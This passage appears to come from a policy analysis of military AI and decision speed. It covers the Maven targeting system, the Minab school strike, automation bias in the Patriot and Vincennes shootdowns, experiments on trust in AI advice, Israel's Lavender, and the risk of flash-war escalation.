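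How much this matters depends on what changed. A new radio frequency has no effect on which targets a drone attacks, but new recognition software may cause a drone that previously attacked tanks to attack tractors as well. The US directive on autonomous weapons sensibly calls for a new senior review only when the algorithms or targets are substantially different. But twelve small monthly changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review. Officials could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one they reviewed, instead of with last month's.

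Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but it doesn't say when an update turns an old weapon into a new one. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews includes existing weapons when a modification alters their function. This test works well for a new warhead but less well for retrained software, which may behave differently although its function on paper is the same.

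The Pentagon has been cutting back on testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent test office, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, to shrink from 94 staff to 46. His AI strategy of January 2026 calls for suppliers' newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and it treats slow testing and certification as obstacles to remove. To meet that deadline, a 90-day review would have to become much shorter or happen mostly after people have begun to use the model.

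Fast redesign and testing can go together. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting software with at least 21 companies. The corps completed development, testing, feedback and release within a 90-day cycle, timed to match its exercises. When soldiers noticed that a recognition algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. The version under test was the one the soldiers were about to use, so there was no backlog. The weakness is that the testers also wanted the system to succeed. They would quickly notice if it missed tanks, but they had less reason to check whether it mistook a clinic for a barracks.

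ARI wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that certification is harder later, because programmes gain supporters during procurement and users come to depend on systems already in service. That is a good reason to start early, but the software certified before the contract may not be the version soldiers use, so the certificate would need renewing after every substantial change.

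If anything, the lag in approval is a reason for an operator under attack to take longer to decide. An operator whose drone received new software last week can't rely on last month's experience to judge when the drone is likely to be wrong.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, now the main American program for finding and choosing targets. This decision-support system grew out of Project Maven, and its main contractor is Palantir, a data analysis company.

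Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites 179 data sources for US Central Command's version in 2024, and industry sources say the number has grown a good deal since. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that may be a target. The user can check the label, select the target and compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. They can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this work and moved the detections between them by hand.

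Large language models, which can read and write ordinary text, were added later. Users can ask them questions about documents and use them to find patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first to do this work, and US forces still used it through Maven in the Iran war, after the Pentagon had fallen out with the company.

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from Probasco. In exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but the hundredfold cut was in the number of people. The exercises also ended with shots at practice targets that had no one living nearby.

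Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, gave one explanation for the saving. He said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If Maven did all the collecting, the analysis would need only 3% of the old cell's 2,000 people, or 60, but the corps used 20. His percentages were surely rough, and the 2,000 included support staff. Taken at face value, though, the figures mean that the new cell also spent less human effort on analysis, or left part of it to the software.

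Staff who no longer have to collect data could use the time saved to give each target about 33 times as much thought, or to handle about 33 times as many targets with no more thought for each than before. The evidence from Iran points mostly to more targets. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike ten times as many targets on the opening day as they could have without it. Kahn and colleagues report that information which once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes.

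Army leaders want to go further, and Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If a cell of 20 shared the work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If one commander had to approve them all, the commander would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than ARI's five-second minimum.

This is the best evidence that networks shorten decisions, though here, as the sceptics argue, the army creates the pressure itself. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) describes a four-day simulation in which operators with AI made decisions faster and with less mental effort. If that holds in combat, AI would make up for some of the lost time. The report gives no figures for how much faster the operators were or how often they were right.

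CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people can easily check the software's labels. Those labels have often been wrong. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. By all accounts the system has improved since then. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent budget programme, and it has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network in the 2027 financial year.

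### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian figures are higher.

The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary US military investigation found that American forces were responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

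An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but noted this in a tool not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays this from the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

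Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The program staff used to prepare the targets also displayed such warnings.

Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and unlikely to be new technology, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The same article says that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though it calls AI's role unclear. In October, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven included it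 among the sites it recommended for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Nobody has reported that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. A person failed to update a record, software passed the record on as a recommendation, and other people accepted it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* is right that the original error was human. But a program that cuts the work on a target list from hours to minutes also removes time in which somebody might have noticed the school.

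No official inquiry has publicly established what AI contributed. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the investigation's findings reached Central Command in April and had been delayed since then by further examination of failures going back years. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published the findings or announced a date for doing so. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered reports that officials meant to wait until after the November elections.

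In its September report, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The finding about the point of impact is consistent with the American account of a mistake, since the missiles could have hit exactly where planners had mistakenly aimed them. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that US forces clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if they did not intend to hit children.

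Checking was feasible. The building couldn't move, it had been a school for years, and no incoming missile forced a quick decision. Semafor notes that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. At ten minutes a target, 20 people could have looked up all 1,000 of the first day's targets online in a little over eight hours. Commanders may have had good reasons to strike everything at once, since surprise works only on the first day, but they could have checked the targets the week before.

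It is unclear whether they tried. American procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff confirm that the intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Bloomberg's sources said the military's civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. The Pentagon had cut such staff, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, Turse (2026) reported in July in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

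The strike is therefore strong evidence that a military can leave itself too little time to check targets, but no evidence that the enemy's speed forced it to. It also counts against blaming data sharing itself, because the 2019 note might have saved the school if the analyst's tool had been linked to the target database.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares every target with public maps and flags any that look odd for a person to review seems well worth having. But the planners already had alerts that their information was old. Another alert will help only if someone has to deal with it before the target can go on the list.

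## How people judge targets under time pressure

The planners of the Minab strike did not have to hurry, but an air-defence crew may have a minute or less to judge an approaching object. Waiting for the crew's approval makes sense only if people this rushed catch mistakes the machine would make alone.

Suppose a system marks 100 tracks as hostile, but ten of them are friendly aircraft and the other 90 are missiles. An operator who rejects half of the friendly tracks and a tenth of the hostile ones saves five aircraft and lets nine missiles through. Whether that result is acceptable depends on what the missiles would hit. An operator with automation bias, or too much trust in the machine, would shoot down more of the aircraft. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, would let more missiles through.

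Writers on the subject usually illustrate automation bias with the Patriot accidents of 2003 and algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an airliner, though neither case is a perfect example.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

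The Tornado had begun descending towards its base when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered many types of these missiles from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. A missile symbol appeared on the screen, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado didn't answer because its transponder had a fault that the men flying it didn't know about, and the Patriot crew fired.

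The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry. ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the inquiry is the better source because it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. By the inquiry's figure, the crew had about twelve times the five seconds that ARI wants Congress to guarantee, and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

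The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system", and the training concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. This crew also had little other information to check the symbol on the screen against. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

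The crew did check, and it followed its rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. Much of what happened over Kuwait fits that description.

In the second accident, the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" and the system fired by itself, killing Nathan White, an American pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The director misunderstood what a setting did, rather than misjudging whether to trust a recommendation. A longer countdown might have helped if the screen had displayed a plain warning that the missiles were about to launch.

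### An airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The times below come from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

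| Ship's time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:47 | Flight 655 takes off for Dubai, on a course towards the Vincennes |
| Shortly afterwards | An operator reads a military identification code and announces an F-14 fighter |
| During the approach | Captain Will Rogers learns of the aircraft, with less than five minutes to decide |
| 9:53:45 | The aircraft is about 15 nautical miles away; the altitudes passed to Rogers have been correct so far |
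| The next 20 seconds or so | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending, though it is climbing |
| 9:54:05 | Rogers gives the order to fire |

The missiles killed all 290 people on board, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

The military code may have come from another aircraft. The operator had pointed the query equipment at the airfield, and it didn't automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre questioned the F-14 label.

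Investigators never satisfactorily explained the altitude reports. Three other people on watch shared the operator's belief that the aircraft was descending, though they may not have reached it independently. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public, wrongly, that the plane had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

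In his later endorsement of the investigation, Crowe doubted that either mistake was decisive. He reasoned that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings. That is a reasonable defence of the captain, who had to rely on what his crew told him, but it is less convincing as an argument that nobody could have done better in the time. The crew of a nearby American warship, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The Sides wasn't exchanging fire with gunboats, which suggests that stress and expectation contributed at least as much to the error as the shortage of time.

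The investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' use of the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. Aegis collected accurate data on the aircraft's position and height, but its makers never claimed that it could tell one type of aircraft from another. The crew had no recommendation to reject, and instead misreported the correct data they had.

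### Keeping the first answer

On the usual reading, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted its system too much, while the Vincennes crew trusted its system too little. Training crews to doubt their screens might have saved the Tornado, but it would make an accident like the one on the Vincennes more likely, and training them to trust their screens would have the opposite effect.

A better explanation may be that both crews kept their first identification of the target. In Kuwait, the computer had displayed a missile symbol. Someone on the Vincennes had announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification despite accurate altitude readings. Both crews had also expected such a threat. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi missiles, and the Vincennes crew had been warned that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and might attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

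*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper about medical emergencies, summarises earlier experiments on how people use AI advice under time pressure. When the advice came first, hurried participants were less likely to depart from it, which can look like automation bias. When participants answered before seeing the advice, they were more likely to accept it if they had more time, so the effect of hurry can look like algorithm aversion.

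*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how time pressure affected reliance on AI in a pathology experiment with 28 participants. A score for how far they moved towards the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. This is a modest rise in a small sample, and it doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, since relying on good advice is sensible. Participants with more clinical experience relied on the AI less.

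An army could have operators judge a target before the software shows its own label. Two independent answers are more useful than one that the operator has simply repeated, and the crew would know to look again if they disagreed. But this takes longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes another study, which found that giving the advice first produced faster answers of similar accuracy under time pressure. A crew with a minute could perhaps answer separately, but a crew with ten seconds probably couldn't.

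Accident investigations can't show how often either error happens, because they leave out the cases in which a crew doubts a symbol, waits and turns out to be right. Researchers can at least count both errors in experiments.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues ran such an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, they used only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

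Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised five times without a time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After a participant answered, a supposed teammate usually gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

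The researchers counted a case of automation bias whenever someone switched to a wrong answer from the AI. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so the chance of following wrong advice was higher, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

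These rates understate the harm from the advice because they include people who had no right answer to give up. During practice, cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the timed rounds were about as good, wrong advice overturned roughly one right answer in ten among the cadets and one in three among the public. Many members of the public were probably guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice.

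The figures for algorithm aversion look much worse, at 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they probably overstate it. Kahn and colleagues counted aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant didn't switch answers. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so if every counted round were real aversion, cadets would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. The count almost certainly includes many rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and kept the answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it.

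Cadets were also more likely to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is a good habit if the description is accurate, but in this experiment, advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as those described as still in testing.

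The time limit applied to the first identification. The paper doesn't say whether the cadets also had to hurry when they reconsidered, and in combat one deadline covers both steps. The cadets had also made their own identification before the advice arrived, whereas a targeting program such as Maven draws a box around an object before the officer has formed a view. Both differences make officers in combat likely to follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

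The results also don't show that military training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they were trained. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

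### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested people closer to the real work of targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross copied the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

In a study described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants decided whether to approve strikes using intelligence from either software or human officers. They approved more strikes when the intelligence came from officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. Such explanations also led people to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully,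 according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader's summary of the results on the blog noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, an error that better software would not correct.

Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, meaning that participants did not defer to software more than to human officers. This does not rule out heavy deference to software. If a unit approved 95% of the targets its officers proposed and 85% of those its software proposed, it would be more suspicious of the software but still approve most of its targets. Approving fewer of the software's targets would be good judgment if the software were less reliable than the officers.

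Explanations only help people who have time to read them. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 20 words in five seconds. Kahn and colleagues also note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An officer in a hurry may be reassured by the presence of an explanation without reading it.

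Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a time limit, and the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey. The study is therefore best read as evidence about people who could take their time. The pathology result suggests that a deadline would make them rely more on the software, although nobody appears to have tested this with soldiers deciding on strikes.

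Higher stakes don't reliably make people more sceptical of AI either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to rely more on the AI when it was wrong. This was a trend rather than a firm result, and none of the participants had to consider killing anyone. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

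Another problem is that asking people to approve or reject a given target doesn't account for how that target was selected. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which an AI highlights one building while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. An officer can reject that building, but will find it much harder to notice that the software has left out a better target or the option of sending the aircraft home.

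### Where the three to seven seconds come from

ARI's five-second proposal relies on a claim that people need at least about three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little from having more than about seven. To support this, it cites a Canadian military report on identifying friendly forces and a Dutch experiment about cars.

The Dutch experiment, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), examined how much warning the driver of an automated car needs before taking back control. Thirty-four people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars in view. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or travelling at the same speed.

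Participants needed more time to learn some things about the cars than others. Their memory of which lane the cars were in improved as clips lengthened from one second to three, then levelled off. Their accuracy in counting the cars levelled off at about seven seconds, and in locating them at about twelve. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. A viewer has to find the cars before tracking how they move.

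Three to seven seconds is therefore a fair summary of how long people need to see what is there. Judging movement takes longer, and movement mattered in both accidents. The Tornado's changing flight path would probably have shown that it was not a threat, and the Airbus was climbing when the crew thought it was diving. A display can show some of this directly. Crowe recommended that Aegis screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have spared the operator from working it out from a series of numbers.

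Participants in the Dutch experiment did not have to make any decisions. Lu and colleagues say it mostly tested perception, the first of three levels in a standard model of situation awareness. The other two are understanding what the objects mean and predicting what they will do. All the cars were in plain view, and none was a decoy or disguised. The participants were young, came from an engineering university and knew that a test would follow each clip. The researchers think the results may underestimate the time a driver needs, and a targeting officer's job is harder.

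An officer who has watched the same airspace for an hour may have an easier start than the participants, who saw each road for the first time, because the officer already knows most of what is there. Someone woken by an alarm, or switching between 50 drones, is more like the driver looking up from a book.

Lu and colleagues also cite simulator studies in which drivers had to act. In one, few drivers who got two seconds' warning avoided a hazard safely, while those who got five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers needed at least eight seconds to spot a likely pedestrian hazard as accurately as if they had been driving all along. These results suggest that five seconds' warning is better than two, but not that it is enough to spot a hidden hazard.

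Someone with five seconds can probably notice that a picture doesn't match its label, but can't establish what an ordinary lorry is carrying.

### Twenty seconds with Lavender

The best-known claim about hurried approvals concerns Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. On 3 April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published an investigation that described it as producing a kill list. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises the investigation's main allegations, which are that the military used Lavender to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input and that staff disregarded its error rate of about 10% in identifying people.

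The figure of 20 seconds comes from the same controversy. One of Schneier's readers quoted a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that puts the number of targets in the early weeks at more than 37,000 and cites reports that many operators approved the system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reader asked how that could fit with the paper's finding of algorithm aversion, and whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching. They may well do so, and an officer considering one hypothetical strike also faces a different task from an officer with hundreds of names to review overnight.

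If the figures are right, the need to react quickly doesn't explain the hurry. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to review, so ten officers could finish in about 21 hours each. At half an hour each, the names would take 18,500 hours, or 23 eight-hour days for a hundred analysts, which is a lot of work but feasible for an army. With an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong, though being on the list didn't mean an attack followed.

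The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted in a column on Today in the Markets, it called the system a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified, and said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. Sharma, in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, also reports that the military describes Lavender as a general database that cross-references existing intelligence. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, Israeli procedures include safeguards meant to encourage critical use of such systems. These accounts describe the software's purpose and the rules for using it, but they don't establish how long officers spent on each name.

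Early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect", according to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also says the military probably had a threshold for strikes, and argues that analysts should confirm an identification from other sources, such as phone signals or informants, unless the software rates it as almost certain.

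Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. According to a report carried by the NZ Herald, software estimated the number of civilians near a target from drone footage and phone signals. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, told the reporters that the Israeli military accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-ranking Hamas member. A former legal adviser to the military said that the limit in 2014 was one civilian death for a senior figure. The military says its assessments comply with the law of war. If the soldiers' testimony is accurate, an officer who spent an hour on each name and correctly applied the limit of about 15 would still have approved strikes likely to kill many civilians.

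Doubts about human checking remain. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes David Kovar, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity with Pentagon contracts, as saying that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. Kovar is an outside expert and did not witness the approvals.

The competing accounts are partly compatible, because commanders could have set a threshold while officers still rushed through the names that passed it. The twenty seconds could also have been a final check after hours of earlier work, or the only review anyone did. Without records of what officers saw and when they approved each name, the figure remains a serious but unverified allegation.

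Under time pressure, armies can't rely on the last person in the chain to verify a target. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that the legal duty to verify applies at every stage, including those before the operator sees the target. An analyst could confirm the day before that a phone still belongs to the suspect, which an officer with 20 seconds and a name on a screen can't do.

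## Whether faster decisions make accidental escalation more likely

A mistaken strike kills whoever is at the target. It can also start a war between two states that are already close to war, especially if the other side's machines respond before either government learns of the mistake.

### How two automatic systems could start a fight

Suppose countries A and B each have a drone swarm patrolling a disputed sea boundary. Each government has let its software fire without human approval if it detects an attack. The first event below is an example from Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), and the times are invented.

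| Time | Event | How the other side's software classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sun glints off the water, and A's software labels it a rocket flame | Nothing to classify |
| 1 second | A's drones scatter and switch on their targeting radars | Preparation for an attack |
| 3 seconds | B's drones move into firing positions | Confirmation of the rocket flame |
| 5 seconds | A's drones fire at the nearest B drones | An attack |
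| 8 seconds | B's drones fire back, and also at the ship controlling A's swarm | An attack on a crewed ship |
| 3 minutes | Duty officers on both sides phone their headquarters | |
| 20 minutes | Ministers meet | |

After the first second, both systems worked as their designers intended, and nobody ordered an attack. When the ministers ask who started it, A's records show that B launched a rocket, while B's records show that A fired first.

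Altmann and Sauer expect faster decisions to cause accidental escalation mainly when opposing swarms are close together in a crisis. A swarm that waits for confirmation of an attack may be destroyed, so its programmers have a reason to make it fire early. Rivals also won't test their software against each other in peacetime, so neither side can know how the two systems will interact.

Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on how strong each response is compared with the action that provoked it. If r is that ratio, then

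strength after n responses = strength of the first action × rⁿ

If each response is 20% stronger than the last (r = 1.2), the twentieth is 38 times as strong as the first action, and if each is 20% weaker (r = 0.8), the twentieth is about 1% as strong. Speed determines how many responses occur before a person can intervene, but it doesn't change the ratio. If officers need ten minutes to intervene, they can stop an exchange with one response an hour before the second response. With one response a second, the twentieth comes within 20 seconds, well before they can act.

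Fast systems with restrained rules could therefore be safer than slow ones with aggressive rules. But each government writes only its own rules, and escalation depends on both sides' rules. In another of Altmann and Sauer's examples, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its own about 27% above. Each rule was sensible enough alone, but together they roughly doubled the price every three rounds. Weeks passed before one of the sellers noticed.

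### Flash crash and flash war

Paul Scharre calls the military version of a stock market flash crash a "flash war". He makes the comparison in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), noting that stock-trading programs act in microseconds and have sometimes sent prices tumbling within minutes. The best-known flash crash, on 6 May 2010, wiped out about $1 trillion in market value, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. The market recovered most of the losses within the hour.

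The analogy shows that programs can interact in ways none of their owners wanted, but it is much less useful as a guide to how such an interaction would end. During the crash, the exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then added circuit breakers that halt trading in a single stock if its price moves too fast.

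An exchange can halt trading because it has authority over every trader and can stop them all at once. No such authority exists between states. A government can switch off its own swarm, but it will lose the swarm if the other side keeps firing. Both governments might want to stop but keep fighting because neither can be sure within a few seconds that the other has stopped. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no good way to call a timeout in war.

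A flash war is also less likely than a flash crash because weapons take time to reach their targets, while a trade takes effect almost at once. If two fleets 300 kilometres apart fire subsonic missiles at each other, they have about 17 minutes before the first one lands. However, their software might launch everything in the first minute, and few missiles can be called back. Both sides would also run out of weapons, whereas a trading program can keep selling. A fight between machines could therefore be over in minutes, and the greater danger may be how angry governments respond.

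### What a defender can't tell about a hypersonic weapon

A crew tracking a hypersonic weapon can measure its height and speed but cannot tell what warhead it carries. The United States says its gliders will have only conventional warheads, but a country under attack would have to take that on trust. The same problem arises with other missiles, such as Russia's Kinzhal, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

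Suppose a glider is heading for a base that holds a country's nuclear missiles. If the country's leader waits to find out whether its warhead is nuclear, and it is, the missiles will be destroyed. The leader may therefore feel pressure to launch them before the glider arrives. The attacker can foresee this, and may decide that a small conventional strike is more dangerous than a large one that destroys the nuclear missiles at the outset.

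The target is uncertain too, because a glider can turn late in its flight. If an airfield and a nuclear command post are both within its reach, a strike meant for the airfield may look like an attempt to disarm the country. A government that expects to learn the target only in the last few minutes also has a reason to destroy the launchers before they fire.

Swarms could add to these fears. James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discusses them alongside hypersonic weapons as non-nuclear weapons that could affect nuclear stability. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. Even if an attacker doubted that this would work, the possibility would make the other side more nervous.

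The pressure on a leader depends heavily on what could be lost by waiting. A leader with nuclear missiles on submarines at sea can retaliate even if every missile on land is destroyed, and so might consider a nuclear launch on a false alarm 999 times as bad as losing the land missiles. By the formula used earlier to choose a confidence level, that leader should launch only if at least 99.9% sure of an attack. A leader whose whole arsenal is at the threatened base might consider losing it as bad as launching on a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore reduce the pressure in a way that a faster decision cannot.

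A single glider is also weak evidence that an attacker is trying to disarm a country with hundreds of missiles. The ambiguity is most dangerous for a country with a small arsenal, or in a war where dozens of missiles are already in the air.

### Five missiles on a screen

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reasoned in much the same way in 1983. He was watching for American missiles just after midnight on 26 September when a siren sounded in his bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The computer soon reported five missiles.

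Petrov knew that the warning satellites were new and didn't fully trust them. He also thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He called the ground radar crews, who saw nothing. According to Scharre, Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

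The delay was useful because a second, independent sensor could show that the first was wrong. Real ballistic missiles would have risen high enough for the radars to detect them several minutes before impact. A glider stays below the radar horizon for most of its flight, so an empty radar screen would have given Petrov much weaker evidence against a glider attack.

Petrov drew on knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system, and he had enough time to do so. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence, because he couldn't launch anything himself and the officers above him might also have doubted an attack with five missiles.

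Scharre thinks an automatic system would have done what its programmers told it to. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that this may be true of older software, but a language model knows what is at stake and might be able to ask why anyone would launch only five missiles. Researchers have started testing how such models behave in a crisis.

### Wargames with people and with language models

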